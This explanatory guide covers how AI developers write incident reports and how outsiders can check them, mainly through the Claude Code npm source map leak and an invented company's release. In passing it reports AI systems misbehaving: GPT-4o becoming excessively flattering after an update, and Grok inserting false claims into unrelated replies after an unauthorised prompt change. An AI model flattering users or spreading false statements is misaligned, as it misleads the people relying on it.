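# How AI developers report release failures and security incidents, and how outsiders can check the account

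## How AI products are released and what an incident report must establish

An incident report is a written account of what went wrong, why, whom it affected and what will change. Software engineers often call it a postmortem. AI developers publish such reports when they release a faulty product, ship a file they meant to keep private, discover that an attacker has tampered with their software, or find that their own systems have caused a breach.

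Most of the evidence behind a report is stored on the company's own computers, so outsiders can usually check only part of it. How much they can check depends mainly on the release process, the steps by which a developer turns source code, a model or a prompt into something users receive.

### From source code to the user's machine

Take an invented company, Larkfield, whose coding assistant programmers install on their own computers. Larkfield is about to release version 3.4.0.

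The work starts in a repository, which stores the source code and its past versions. Programmers add changes to it as commits, which record which lines changed, under whose name and when. The date alone is weak evidence because Git, the usual software for this, takes it from the programmer's own computer. NIST's *SSDF Version 1.2* (2025), a draft guide to secure development from the US standards agency, suggests that programmers sign their commits cryptographically and that a code owner approve every change other people make.

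Next, an automated build service fetches the commit and turns the source into a finished program. It also writes a build log, which typically lists the commit, the commands and any errors. GitHub, where many companies keep their code and run their builds, deletes build logs after 90 days by default. Since 1 October 2026 the same limit has also covered the history of build runs and the pass-or-fail checks on each commit, which GitHub used to keep for more than 400 days. An investigator who starts in the fifth month after a build may find only the commit, unless the company saved the other records.

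The build service then packs selected files into a single archive, called the artefact, which is what Larkfield publishes. A settings file determines what goes in, so the artefact can contain files that shouldn't be there even if the source code has no faults. The source of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, leaked this way through a published package. The archive has a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes.

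At this point, someone should approve the release. Microsoft's *Remove artifacts, create status badges, and configure environment protections* describes one way to require this, in which the build pipeline stops until a named reviewer lets it continue. Another way became available in May 2026 on npm, a public registry from which developers download software packages. GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* (2026) explains that the build service can upload an archive to a queue, where it waits until a human maintainer releases it with a second login factor. According to npm's *Staged publishing*, a maintainer can approve up to 100 packages at once with a single authentication, so while the approval record is good evidence that someone with the right credentials was present, it is weak evidence that they opened the archive.

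Once Larkfield uploads the package, npm's registry publicly lists the archive's hash, a signature, the number of files, the unpacked size, the publishing account and the time. Larkfield cannot alter this record later, because a published version never changes and npm's rules prevent anyone from reusing its version number, even after the publisher removes it. In the first 72 hours, a publisher can remove a package only if no other package depends on it. After that, the package must also have a single owner and fewer than 300 downloads in the past week.

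A package may become available some minutes after its developer publishes it. According to GitHub's *npm publish-time malware scanning and dual-use metadata* (2026), npm now scans each new package before anyone can install it, which typically takes about five minutes and can take fifteen or more. Larkfield's "we published at 14:02" and a user's "it appeared at 14:08" may therefore both be right. The publisher cannot withdraw a version during the scan, so an engineer who spots a mistake at 14:03 has to wait for the faulty package to go live before withdrawing it.

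Finally, the user's computer downloads the archive, checks it against the registry's hash and usually records the version and hash in a local file. Thousands of copies may soon exist that Larkfield cannot change or delete, and these are the best evidence available to an outsider. Some packages also carry a provenance attestation, a signed statement of which build system made the artefact and from which source, though npm warns that this does not guarantee the code is harmless.

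### Hosted models and prompts

All this evidence exists because the user receives a file. With a hosted model, the user instead sends text to the company's servers and gets text back. The company can swap the model, change its settings or rewrite the system prompt (the standing instructions placed ahead of each conversation) at any time, and no registry assigns the change a number. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports that providers typically offer "version-pinned" access, which signals that a given name will keep leading to the same model. Developers, researchers and regulators rely on that signal, but third parties mostly do not monitor whether the model stays the same.

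Outsiders can detect some changes to a hosted model. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) searched for prompts on which a model's two most likely first words are practically tied. Even with randomness set to the minimum, the model sometimes gives one word and sometimes the other. A very small change to the model breaks the tie, and one word then dominates. The researchers sent such prompts to 53 hosted models every day for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. A public changelog directly confirmed one of them, in which the provider Together AI had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different model.

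Such a test detects a difference, which can have many causes. New server hardware can change a model's answers, and so can retraining. *AgentProv* (2026) reports a worse problem with tests that compare text, which wrongly flag an honest provider for substituting another model when it adds its own system prompt.

Outsiders may have little evidence for checking a developer's account of an incident, as happened with the chatbot Grok. In May 2025, Grok began making false statements about South African race relations in reply to unrelated questions. In a statement that appears in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, its developer, xAI, blamed an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt and said the change had bypassed code review. Users had seen the replies, which confirmed the event but not xAI's explanation. heise online's *Manipulation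 of the system prompt* pointed out that xAI did not say how an unauthorised person had obtained such access, or why nobody noticed at first. The company promised to publish Grok's prompts from then on, but the public still has to trust that xAI's servers are running the published versions.

Many AI products combine software that users install with a service that the developer hosts. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, concerns a program that users install but that depends on a hosted model. Anthropic traced weeks of complaints to three changes: a lower default setting for how long the model reasons, a bug that made it keep discarding its earlier reasoning, and a prompt instruction to write less. Anthropic fixed the bug in version 2.1.101, and anyone with copies of that version and the previous one can compare them. Anthropic also mentions an internal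 experiment on its servers that made the bug harder to reproduce, but outsiders cannot make a similar comparison there.

### Four kinds of claim

A company that writes an incident report is making four kinds of claim, and evidence that settles one may be useless for the next.

Files, timestamps and saved outputs can often establish what happened, if the claim is exact enough to test. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends that every report name the exact model and system version. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares several official and proposed reporting forms and finds that the European Commission's has fields for a start date, an end date and a date of detection but does not formally define them. "End" could mean the day the company repaired the system or the day the harm stopped. One remedy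 the paper discusses is to mark each date as known, estimated or unknown. Anthropic's case would be hard to record on any such form, because the company began investigating complaints in early March, before two of the three changes had taken place.

**Why it happened.** A root cause is a condition without which the incident would not have happened. Investigators can rarely identify it from the damaged product alone. SLSA, an industry specification for securing software releases, lists known attacks by the stage of the release process they target. In its examples, attackers inserted malicious commits into the source code of the programming language PHP and compromised the build system at SolarWinds. At Codecov, they used leaked credentials to upload a malicious file directly. Any of these attacks could result in the public receiving bad software, so an investigator would need commits, build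 logs and access records to determine which stage had failed.

Incidents often have more than one root cause. Anthropic's reasoning bug was a coding error, but it also got past human and automated reviews and several kinds of test. When Anthropic later ran its review tool on the same change, using a newer model and including the surrounding code, the tool found the bug. Correct code would have prevented the incident, and a better review probably would have too. If a company names only one of these causes, its account may be true but incomplete.

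**Who was affected.** Usage data is the evidence for this, and the company holds nearly all of it. Public download counts are a poor substitute because automated systems also download packages, and one person may download the same package many times. Chauvin and colleagues mention earlier faults at Anthropic, in 2025, that affected 16% of requests to one Claude model at the peak. Nobody could have calculated or disputed that figure without the traffic logs. Companies may not have the number at first either, so Sidhu and colleagues suggest making the count of people harmed optional or leaving it for a follow-up report. The answer also depends on whom the reporting form counts. The Commission's form covers users, while the OECD's covers wider groups such as children and businesses.

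A company's account of **what it has fixed** combines completed repairs with promised changes. Outsiders can check a repair to downloadable software by inspecting the new version. A specific change promised after an incident, called a corrective action, needs an owner, a date and a test of completion. Anthropic promised to have "a larger share of internal staff" use the same build of Claude Code as the public, but gave no number or deadline. Even a reader with full access to the company would struggle to say when it had kept that promise.

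### Three grades of checkability

Because a single report can contain all of this, a grade has to attach to each statement separately.

- **Confirmed by public evidence:** records that the company could not have altered afterwards establish the statement, and a stranger who repeats the check will get the same result.
- **Consistent with public evidence:** the public record fits the statement, but it would fit at least one serious rival explanation as well.
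- **Not testable from outside:** no public evidence bears on the statement either way.

If public evidence contradicts a statement, no grade applies; either the company has to correct the statement or the checker has made a mistake.

Suppose Larkfield's version 3.4.0 goes wrong, and the company issues a report of five sentences.

| Larkfield's statement | Kind of claim | Grade | Grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
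| "Version 3.4.0 contained a file with an access key to our test server." | What happened | Confirmed | Anyone whose copy matches the registry's hash can open it and find the file. |
| "An engineer deleted a line from the packaging settings by mistake." | Why | Consistent | The line is missing from the published settings, but an intruder could have deleted it too. |
| "Nobody outside the company used the key." | Who was affected | Not testable | Only Larkfield has the server's access logs. |
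| "Version 3.4.1 leaves the file out." | What is fixed | Confirmed | Anyone can open the new version. |
| "A second engineer now inspects every archive before release." | What is fixed | Not testable | The inspection takes place inside the company. |

Going through the statements one at a time also shows that Larkfield has not said whether it cancelled the key, which every copy of 3.4.0 still contains.

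The grades measure evidence, not honesty, so Larkfield's third sentence may still be true. The grades can also change. Larkfield could raise the second sentence's grade by giving an outside investigator its commit history and access records, if it still has them. NIST suggests archiving each release's files along with the release's hashes and provenance data, which is far easier to do on the day of release than after an incident.

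### Who acts on these reports

Users read an incident report to decide whether to update, uninstall or change a password, so they mostly need to know what happened and whether the fix works. With downloadable software, these are the claims outsiders are most likely to confirm.

Other readers depend mostly on the harder claims, which concern the cause, the number of people affected and the promised reforms. A business customer has to work out whether its own data was involved, whether to warn its clients and whether to renew the contract. Regulators decide whether the event meets a legal definition and whether to investigate. Lawmakers use the same accounts to judge whether existing duties are strong enough. Investors and insurers use them to estimate what the incident will cost and how likely another one is. A buyer of a vendor's closed software is in a similar position even without an incident.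 SLSA notes that there is no canonical source repository to compare the product with, so the buyer has to judge how far it can trust the vendor's claims.

More openness would help, but Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that it cannot be enough, because many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and need an expert to interpret them. They propose giving independent auditors access to non-public information and using four levels of assurance to show how far readers can rely on an auditor's conclusions. At the lower levels, the auditor still relies heavily on what the company provides. Only at the highest level could an auditor rule out significant deception by the company, and in January 2026 Brundage and colleagues judged the top two levels not yet feasible.

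## Testing a company's explanation against the published files

An outsider testing a company's account of a faulty release should first save the published artefact and its hash, because the company may remove the artefact within hours. They should then compare its files with the previous version's, read the registry's timestamps, list the rival explanations and work out what each one predicts.

Anthropic's leak of the source code for Claude Code shows how far outsiders can test a company's explanation against the published files. In late March 2026 the company published version 2.1.88 on npm, and the package included a 59.8 MB source map. A source map is a debugging file that links compressed code back to the readable original, and companies that keep their source private normally leave it out. On 31 March the security researcher Chaofan Shou announced on X that the map had exposed Claude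 Code's source. The Hacker News reported more than 512,000 lines in nearly 2,000 files, and most other reports give about 1,900 files.

Users already had the program in compressed form, as a commenter pointed out in InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File*. The leak added the original names, comments and file structure, but did not include the Claude model itself. Some posts on social media claimed that Anthropic had lost its entire internal codebase. *Claude Code Leak Claims in April 2026* (2026), an analysis of the public records, found no support for this, since the package for one program contains much less than all of a company's repositories and servers.

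Anthropic responded with an emailed press statement, which Ghaffary and Anderson quoted that day in *Anthropic accidentally exposes system behind Claude Code*. A spokesperson said that a release had included "some internal source code" and that no sensitive customer data or credentials were "involved or exposed". The spokesperson called it a packaging issue caused by "human error, not a security breach", and said the company was rolling out measures to prevent a repeat. Nolan (2026) also reports the claim that nobody had bypassed the normal release safeguards, in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code*.

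### Saving and comparing the files

Downloading a package without installing it is safest, because some packages run code during installation. The checker then computes the archive's hash, compares it with the one npm lists, and saves npm's entry for that version. A match shows that the copy is the file npm distributed, even if it came from someone else. People who installed 2.1.88 while it was available may have a second record of the hash on their own computers.

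News articles are worth saving too. According to an editor's note, Nolan's article now includes additional comment from Anthropic and technical clarifications from one of the sources. A reader who sees only the final version cannot tell which criticism the company was answering, or whether the critic had already changed it.

The file lists are the easiest thing to compare. SOCRadar, a security company, published a screenshot of 2.1.88 showing the map (cli.js.map) beside the program (cli.js), a settings file (package.json) and a readme. *Claude Code Leak Claims in April 2026* lists the contents of 2.1.92, four releases later. The other files are still there, but the map is gone. The program also no longer ends with the line that normally directs debugging software to a map.

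Accounts can seem to contradict each other when they only use different units. *Claude Code source code leaked again via npm source map* (CodePawl, 2026) gives the map's size as 57 MB instead of 59.8 MB. The figures agree if CodePawl counted a megabyte as 1,048,576 bytes, as many programs do.

Comparing version 2.1.88 with the one just before it would reveal more about the cause than comparing it with a later one. Several writers blame the .npmignore file, which lists what npm should leave out of the archive. Trend Micro's *Weaponizing Trust Signals* states that this file failed to exclude source maps. But if the previous version had no source map, a line that had always been missing from .npmignore cannot be the whole explanation. Something else must have changed on the day of the release, such as a build setting or how an employee carried it out.

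Outsiders probably cannot inspect .npmignore, since the contents of 2.1.92 do not include it. The confident claims that a line was missing from it are therefore informed guesses. Outsiders can inspect package.json, where a developer may instead list the files that npm should include. If that list was the same in 2.1.88 and the versions just before and after it, a change to the list did not cause the leak.

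### Whether the map contained the source

Accounts of the leak differ on whether the map contained all the source or only pointed to a zip archive on Anthropic's cloud storage that anyone could download. An open archive would be a second fault that removing the npm package would not fix, so "release packaging issue" would be an incomplete description.

*VibeGuard* (Xie, 2026) explains how to tell whether a source map exposes a program's original code. A source map is a text file with labelled fields that debugging software uses to match places in the compressed program to places in the original. A map that lists only these positions reveals little, but one with a filled-in `sourcesContent` field contains the original code. Anyone with a saved copy of version 2.1.88 can open its map and check that field.

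CodePawl apparently did so on 31 March, while the package was still on npm, and reported that the map contained the full source and that extracting it took seconds. Trend Micro also names the sourcesContent field, and *Inside Claude Code*, a newsletter article, reports that Shou decoded the files from the map before publishing them. The size fits too, since 59.8 MB divided among 512,000 lines is about 117 bytes a line, ample room for code. Xie gives the same account but cites an article in The Register. According to SC Media's *Claude Code source code inadvertently leaked*, that article attributed the archive story to Shou, so Xie's paper adds little independent support.

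Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* and InfoQ both give the archive version. That version may have arisen because Shou's post linked directly to a hosted archive, as VentureBeat's *Claude Code's source code appears to have leaked* reports. Some readers could have mistaken a copy Shou had made for one Anthropic had left open. However, SC Media's summary specifically mentions a reference inside the map, and Trend Micro mentions a public storage bucket as well as the embedded source.

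The map very probably contained the source, but it is unclear whether it also led to an open archive. The saved map would show whether there was an address, but not whether the address worked. To establish that, somebody would have had to try it on the day and record the result.

### What the timestamps rule out

According to *Claude Code Leak Claims in April 2026*, npm recorded version 2.1.88 at 22:36:48 UTC on 30 March, which was 3:36 on Monday afternoon in San Francisco. VentureBeat wrote that the package had gone live on Tuesday morning, and on Tuesday Anthropic's spokesperson told Axios that the release had happened "earlier today". The spokesperson may have been thinking of the discovery. By VentureBeat's timing, Shou posted at 4:23 a.m. in New York, when the map had been public for nearly ten hours. Anyone who used the spokesperson's statement to work out how long the map had been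 exposed would miss most of that time.

The new versions released after the leak seem to have followed Anthropic's usual daily schedule, although *Claude Code Leak Claims in April 2026* treats them as a sign that the company responded quickly. Version 2.1.89 came out about 25 hours after 2.1.88. Those two and the next three versions came out one each weekday from Monday to Friday, all between about 3:30 and 5:10 p.m. in San Francisco. The urgent step was removing 2.1.88, and the timestamps in the analysis do not include the time of removal.

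Timestamps can also rule out a suspected cause. On 31 March attackers published malicious versions of axios, a code library that Claude Code uses (unrelated to the news outlet). InfoQ dates these versions to between 00:21 and 03:29 UTC. Anthropic had published Claude Code 2.1.88 an hour and three-quarters before the first of them appeared, so they cannot have interfered with its build. They may still have harmed Claude Code's users, and The Hacker News advised anyone who had installed or updated the program through npm in those three hours to replace their passwords and keys.

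### Rival explanations

At least four explanations are worth testing: a packaging mistake, a fault in the build tool, an intruder, and an employee who leaked the source code on purpose.

If the leak was an honest mistake, the release should look ordinary except for one extra file, which later versions leave out. The file lists fit that well. An intruder would be more likely to alter the program itself or to publish from an unfamiliar account, which npm's entry for the version would show. Trend Micro's researchers looked for malware connected with the leak and found it on fake download pages, but they treated the package itself as a simple error. An intruder who only wanted to embarrass Anthropic would also have had easier ways to publish stolen source code than putting it in a debugging file and waiting for someone to look.

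A deliberate leak by an employee is harder to exclude because it could have produced the same package as a mistake would. There is no evidence that an employee did this, but only Anthropic's internal records could rule it out.

Public records often fit opposite explanations. Shortly after the leak, someone registered five npm packages under names that Anthropic used internally. The Hacker News first presented this as the start of an attack on people trying to compile the leaked code. It later reported in an update that Anthropic appeared to have reserved the names to keep attackers from using them. The packages were empty, as one would expect whether an attacker was waiting for downloads or Anthropic was blocking attackers.

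### The theory of a bug in Bun

The fault in the build tool became the most popular rival explanation. Anthropic builds Claude Code with Bun, a tool for building and running JavaScript programs. Anthropic acquired Bun in December 2025 (Willison, 2025).

On 11 March 2026, *fix(html): disable source maps in production mode for HTML bundles* (robobun, 2026) proposed a fix for a bug in Bun that made source maps publicly accessible even when a developer had turned development mode off. On 23 March the fix was still waiting for approval, and a user asked whether the review had got stuck. A week later Anthropic leaked its own source code through a source map, and people understandably connected the leak to the bug.

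By 1 April, a blog post called *Claude Code Source Code Leak* (2026) was presenting the Bun bug as the established cause. NodeSource's *Anthropic Accidentally Leaked Claude Code's Entire Source* had a section on how a known Bun bug had "exposed everything". Kilo's *Claude Code Source Leak*, presented as a factual roundup, called the bug the likely root cause and credited The Hacker News, whose article as updated on 3 April does not mention Bun. Xie then repeated the theory in an academic paper, citing the original bug report. None of the four offers evidence that the bug affected Claude Code, though a reader who saw them all might have taken them as independent confirmation.

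Jarred Sumner, who created Bun, rejected the theory. AkitaOnRails' *Claude Code's Source Code Leaked* (2026) quotes his reply that the bug "has nothing to do with claude code" and concerns Bun's development server for web pages. Claude Code runs in a terminal and does not use that server. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code's development, agreed. *Claude Code Leaked 512,000 Lines of Source* quotes his reply that the leak was "not related to bun. Just a developer error."

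Neither denial is independent. Anthropic's *Live coding session with Boris Cherny and Jarred Sumner* (2026) lists both speakers as Anthropic staff, and Anthropic would also have been responsible for a fault in Bun. The proposed repair is better evidence because its author wrote it before the leak. It changes only the code that Bun's web server uses to deliver HTML pages. The bug it fixes makes a running server send source maps to visitors, which is different from adding a file to an npm archive. Anyone who can read the change can therefore reject the theory that this bug caused the leak without trusting Anthropic.

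A weaker version of the explanation, that Bun generates source maps by default, may be true. InfoQ and Trend Micro both say so, though neither cites Bun's documentation. A programmer could check by building a small program with the version of Bun that Anthropic used. Even if this is the default, Anthropic's engineers could have changed it, and if they left it on, they still had to keep the map out of the archive.

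### Grading Anthropic's claims

The grades that applied to Larkfield's invented report work for Anthropic's claims too.

| Anthropic's claim | Grade | Evidence that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| A release included internal source code | Confirmed | A copy of 2.1.88 that matches npm's hash |
| The cause was human error | Consistent | The release log and the history of the packaging settings |
| It was not a security breach | Consistent, if "breach" means an intrusion | Access records for the build system and the npm account |
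| No sensitive customer data or credentials were exposed | Consistent | A full search of a matching copy, and of the archive if there was one |
| Nobody bypassed normal safeguards | Not testable | The written release procedure, compared with the log |
| Measures are being rolled out | Not testable | A list of the measures, with dates |

"Human error" is hard to refute because almost any packaging fault involves a person at some point. It also leaves open what the person did. Before the leak, Cherny had said that Claude Code wrote all of Cherny's own contributions to the program. Xie uses this to present the leak as a failure of AI-written software, but it is not good evidence for that, because nobody outside Anthropic knows who or what wrote the packaging settings, which the company could easily have disclosed.

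Whether the leak was a "security breach" depends on the definition. There is no public sign of an intruder, but a confidential file reached the public without the company's permission, and many people would call that a breach whoever caused it. AkitaOnRails made roughly this objection, calling the company's statement technically true but pointing out that the result was the same. It would have been more useful for Anthropic to say that it had checked its access records and found no intrusion, because an investigator could later test that claim.

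Outsiders can check the claim about credentials more easily than most claims of this kind. Normally only the company can see what an incident exposed, but here the exposed material was a file that thousands of people downloaded. A checker can search a copy for passwords and access keys with standard tools, though these may miss an unusual format. Xie reports that the map included internal database addresses and lists them under hardcoded secrets. A database address is a credential only if it contains a password, which some do. Xie does not reproduce the addresses or cite a source for them, so the report is a reason to search the file but does not refute the claim.

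Outsiders can confirm that version 2.1.92 has no map, but not that Anthropic has taken the measures it promised to keep maps out of future versions. InfoQ noted that the company had not publicly described any specific steps beyond removing the affected package.

### Three accounts of the mistake

Cherny gave more detail than the spokesperson in posts quoted in ITPro's *There was a manual deploy step that should have been better automated*. Cherny blamed a manual step in the release and wrote that such a mistake is "never an individual's fault", because the cause is the process, the culture or the infrastructure. Cherny added that the team had already improved the automation and would make "a couple more" improvements, but did not say what the step was, or whether someone had forgotten it or done it wrongly.

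The spokesperson blamed human error and Cherny blamed the process, but these explanations are compatible because a person made a mistake at a step that software should have handled. The leak probably required both the mistake and the reliance on a manual step, so both count as root causes. Cherny's explanation is more useful because the company can change its process.

Roy Paz, a researcher at the security company LayerX, suggested to Nolan that someone had taken a shortcut that bypassed the normal safeguards. Anthropic denied this. Both could be right only if they meant different things by "safeguards". Paz might have meant automated checks that a manual release skips, while Anthropic might have considered the manual release its normal procedure.

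Paz also said that the process apparently "wasn't in place" and that a single misconfiguration or misclick had exposed the code. This fits Anthropic's denial much better than a shortcut does, since nobody can bypass a check that does not exist, and it also fits Cherny's account. Most likely, an employee followed the usual procedure but made a mistake at a manual step, and no later check caught it. If so, Paz was wrong about the shortcut. This is an inference from three short comments, and the evidence that would test it is private.

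If Anthropic's denial is correct, it is not very reassuring, because the normal safeguards were operating and still let through a 59.8 MB file that should not have been published. Xie argues that checking the source code would not have helped, because the map was a legitimate product of the build and became a problem only when it entered the published archive. The check has to come between the build and publication.

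Xie built such a check and tried it on eight small invented projects, including an imitation of the Claude Code package. The check raised ten warnings about the imitation and blocked its release, which shows that a simple program can recognise a source map containing source code. The test cannot confirm the presumed cause, because Xie designed the imitation around it, with source maps turned on and no .npmignore file. npm also has a command that lists an archive's contents before publication, which InfoQ mentions as one of several easy precautions.

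To decide between Paz's explanation and Anthropic's, an investigator would need the release procedure as it stood in March and the log from 30 March. A provenance attestation would not be enough, because it does not show whether anyone checked the contents. If Anthropic ran the build on GitHub with the default settings, the log expired on 28 June.

### Earlier exposures

Anthropic had made a similar mistake before. Nolan reports that an early version of Claude Code exposed its original code in February 2025, and that Anthropic removed the software. CodePawl adds that the cause was again a source map in the npm package, and that someone recovered the map from a text editor's undo history after Anthropic cleared npm's stored copies.

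The number of earlier leaks is uncertain. Axios called the 2026 leak the second in just over a year, while InfoQ described it as reportedly the third error of this kind. CodePawl also counts three, including one around September 2025 for which it gives no version number or other evidence. Noqta's *Claude Code Source Map Leak* names two versions from 2025 that contained maps, 0.2.8 and 0.2.28. Counting these as separate leaks would bring the total to three without one in September. Copies of both versions reportedly survived on servers that mirror npm's packages, so a checker might still be able to confirm Noqta's claim.

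Even one earlier leak weakens "human error" as a complete explanation. Anthropic knew from February 2025 that a source map could get into the package and expose the source code. Thirteen months later, the release still depended on a manual step. Either Anthropic had not added a check for source maps or the check did not work, and a good incident report would include that detail.

Five days before Shou's post, Anthropic had learned of a different exposure. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat*, reported that the system behind Anthropic's website would give unpublished files to anyone who knew how to request them, without a login. The system treated every uploaded file as public unless someone marked it private. Alexandre Pauwels, a University of Cambridge security researcher who reviewed the material for the article, found close to 3,000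 unpublished files, including descriptions of an unreleased model and a private event for chief executives. Anthropic closed the access after the magazine contacted the company.

Anthropic blamed "human error" here too, in configuring an external tool, and said its own AI tools were not involved. It described the material as early drafts of content it had considered for publication. But Nolan reported that the collection also included what appeared to be an internal image with a title about an employee's "parental leave", which does not fit that description.

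The two exposures had separate technical causes, but they may share a weakness. Files on the website were public unless somebody remembered to restrict them, and the same was true of the npm package if the accounts of .npmignore are right. A company that has two such accidents in a week should probably review its default settings before considering whether its employees were at fault.

The website case is harder to check afterwards. npm kept a public record of the faulty release, with a version number and a time, but there was no such record for the website. Other researchers therefore could not repeat Pauwels's count once Anthropic had closed the access.

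### After the package is gone

Anthropic had not published an incident report on the leak by 5 April, according to *Claude Code Leak Claims in April 2026*, and its release notes for the next four versions did not mention the map. It appears not to have published a report by December 2026 either, although the leak prompted a letter from Josh Gottheimer, a member of the US Congress. The company's public account consists of the press statement, Cherny's posts and some replies to journalists.

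Anthropic's statement on the leak identified the faulty release only as "a Claude Code release". Anthropic was able to write a fuller account, as it did on 23 April when it explained Claude Code's declining quality and gave dates, causes and a version number for one of the repairs. Fortune (2026) quoted a user who appreciated that postmortem but did not trust that Anthropic had resolved every problem. A sceptic like this could use the version number to start checking.

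Anthropic had good reason to remove 2.1.88, since leaving it up would have let more people download its private source from npm. But removing it also ended the simplest way to check what had happened. By 5 April, the link to the archive returned an error, though npm still listed the version and its publication time. *Claude Code Leak Claims in April 2026* therefore treats even the source map as plausible but not fully verified, although anyone could have opened it five days earlier.

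Someone who starts late has to find a copy, which is difficult to do safely or legally. Anthropic sent copyright notices to GitHub, which at first removed a network of about 8,100 repositories. AkitaOnRails recounts that Anthropic withdrew most of the request the next day and limited it to one repository and 96 copies. CPO Magazine reports that owners of legitimate repositories had complained about wrongful removals. Criminals also exploited the demand. Trend Micro found 104 repositories with related keywords that were created within a week of the leak, and confirmed that two of them distributed malware.

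The hash therefore becomes more important after a release is removed. If npm's entry or an early user's installation record still includes the hash, an investigator can tell a true copy of 2.1.88 from an altered one without relying on whoever supplied it. Without the hash, even a true copy is weak evidence, because the investigator can't confirm that it is unaltered.

Anthropic could have removed the archive and still published a list of its files, with the size and hash of each. The list would not have revealed any code, but people with copies could have used it to confirm what the company had released, and others could have compared it with the lists for earlier and later versions.

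A company's claim can be easy to check when the file is still available. Sumner had written that Claude Code used a new version of Bun from release 2.1.181 onwards. In July 2026, Willison (2026) used two commands to search the copy of Claude Code on his computer for Bun's version number. He found 1.4.0, which supported Sumner's claim because the latest public release of Bun was 1.3.14.

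## Writing the incident report

Anthropic appears never to have published a full incident report on the Claude Code leak. A company that writes one usually needs several versions, because users want a warning within hours and finding the cause may take weeks.

Sidhu and colleagues make this the first of five principles for reporting AI incidents. Under it, each report has a label (initial, follow-up or final), an automatic timestamp and an ID number that links it to related reports. They designed this for reports to an outside body, but the labels would help readers of a company blog just as much, because a reader can't tell from the heading "update" whether the company is still investigating.

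### First statement, follow-up and final report

The first statement is mainly for users, who need to know which version is faulty, how to check whether they have it and what to do next. It doesn't need to give a cause. The form that Sidhu and colleagues propose has one box for what the system did or failed to do, which instructs reporters to leave out causal explanations, and another for suspected causes. This keeps a wrong first guess out of the description.

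Larkfield, the invented company that published an access key by accident, might write this on the day:

> Version 3.4.0 of our coding assistant, which we published on npm at 14:02 UTC today, contains an access key to one of our test servers. We cancelled the key at 14:52 UTC. If you have 3.4.0, please install 3.4.1. We do not yet know whether anyone used the key. We will publish an update by 17:00 UTC tomorrow.

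The follow-up should give whatever has changed since the last report, such as a newly discovered faulty version, a better count of downloads or a likely cause. It should also say which earlier statements it replaces. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), NIST's current guidance, advises sharing lessons as soon as the team identifies them, though companies are often tempted to save everything for the end. The reason it gives is that recovery used to take a day or two and now often takes weeks or months.

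The final report contains the full sequence of events, the causes, the repairs and the lessons. It can leave some questions open as long as it lists them. Legal deadlines may force a company to send each stage of the report to an authority earlier than it would like.

### Known, estimated or unknown

Sidhu and colleagues would mark numbers of people and financial losses, as well as dates, as known, estimated or unknown. The marks are useful for causes too. Writers should cite the record that establishes a known fact, give a range and method for an estimate, and explain what would settle an unknown and whether anyone is trying to find out.

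If a report calls something "unknown" without saying what the company checked, readers can't tell whether the company searched and found nothing or never looked. Denials can be ambiguous in the same way. "Nobody used the key" is a stronger claim than most companies can support. "We found no logins with the key in the server's log from 14:02 to 14:52" is narrower, but readers learn what the company checked and for which period.

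*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* describes a case in which OpenAI was right to hedge about the cause of a failure. In April 2025, an update made its model GPT-4o excessively flattering. OpenAI had made several training changes that each looked beneficial on its own, and wrote that together they "may have played a part". This was an estimate, and readers who repeated it as fact would claim more than OpenAI did.

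The marks show how sure the company is, whereas the grades of checkability show how much a stranger can confirm.

### The fields

Larkfield's final report could fit its main findings into nine fields.

| Field | Larkfield's entry |
|---|---|
| Affected versions | 3.4.0 only, with the archive's full hash. We opened the ten previous archives and none contains the file (known). |
| Timeline, in UTC, 6 May | 14:02 we publish 3.4.0; 14:31 a user emails us; 14:40 an engineer confirms the fault; 14:52 we cancel the key; 15:20 we publish 3.4.1; 15:26 we deprecate 3.4.0 (all known). |
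| Detection | A user told us. None of our own checks raised an alarm (known). |
| Impact | 212 downloads (known), by perhaps 50 to 150 people (estimated from our update statistics). No login with the key before we cancelled it (known from the server's log). |
| Root causes | An engineer deleted a line from the packaging settings, and nothing compared the finished archive with a list of expected files (known). |
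| Contributing cause | The reviewer had eleven other changes to approve that day and may have hurried (estimated). |
| Evidence kept | The archive, build log, settings history and server log, for two years. |
| Corrective action | The release manager will add an automatic check of the file list by 30 June. Test: a build with a dummy key in it must fail. |
| Open question | Did the reviewer see the deleted line? (Unknown; we will interview the reviewer this week.) |

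A contributing cause makes an incident more likely or more harmful without being necessary for it. The reviewer's workload is a contributing cause because a rested reviewer might also have missed the line.

Times need a time zone, preferably UTC throughout. They may also need a source, because computers' clocks can differ. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian et al., 2026) lists inconsistent clocks and delays among the technical problems of reporting incidents with AI agents, whose parts may run in parallel on several machines. If one machine's clock is two minutes slow, a report can put an effect before its cause. The remedy is to state whether each time comes from npm's registry, the company's servers or somebody's memory.

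An incident report should have a separate field for how the fault was detected, because companies often learn of a fault from someone else. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of incidents in generative AI cloud services, in which people reported 38.3% and automated monitors detected the rest. If the report identifies the source of the first alarm, readers can tell whether the company's monitoring worked.

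Evidence can disappear before the report is finished. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* notes that Anthropic kept the inputs and outputs of its models for 30 days by default in 2025. A company with a similar policy has to stop the deletion as soon as it suspects an incident. It can publish a redacted log but should keep the complete one for investigators. Nelson and colleagues add that the team should record its own actions during the investigation and protect those records from tampering. Otherwise an outsider who finds a changed file on a server may not be able to tell whether the attacker or the company's engineers changed it.

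### How the published templates differ

Several organisations have published templates or guidance for incident reports, and a company that followed only one could leave out facts that another organisation considers essential.

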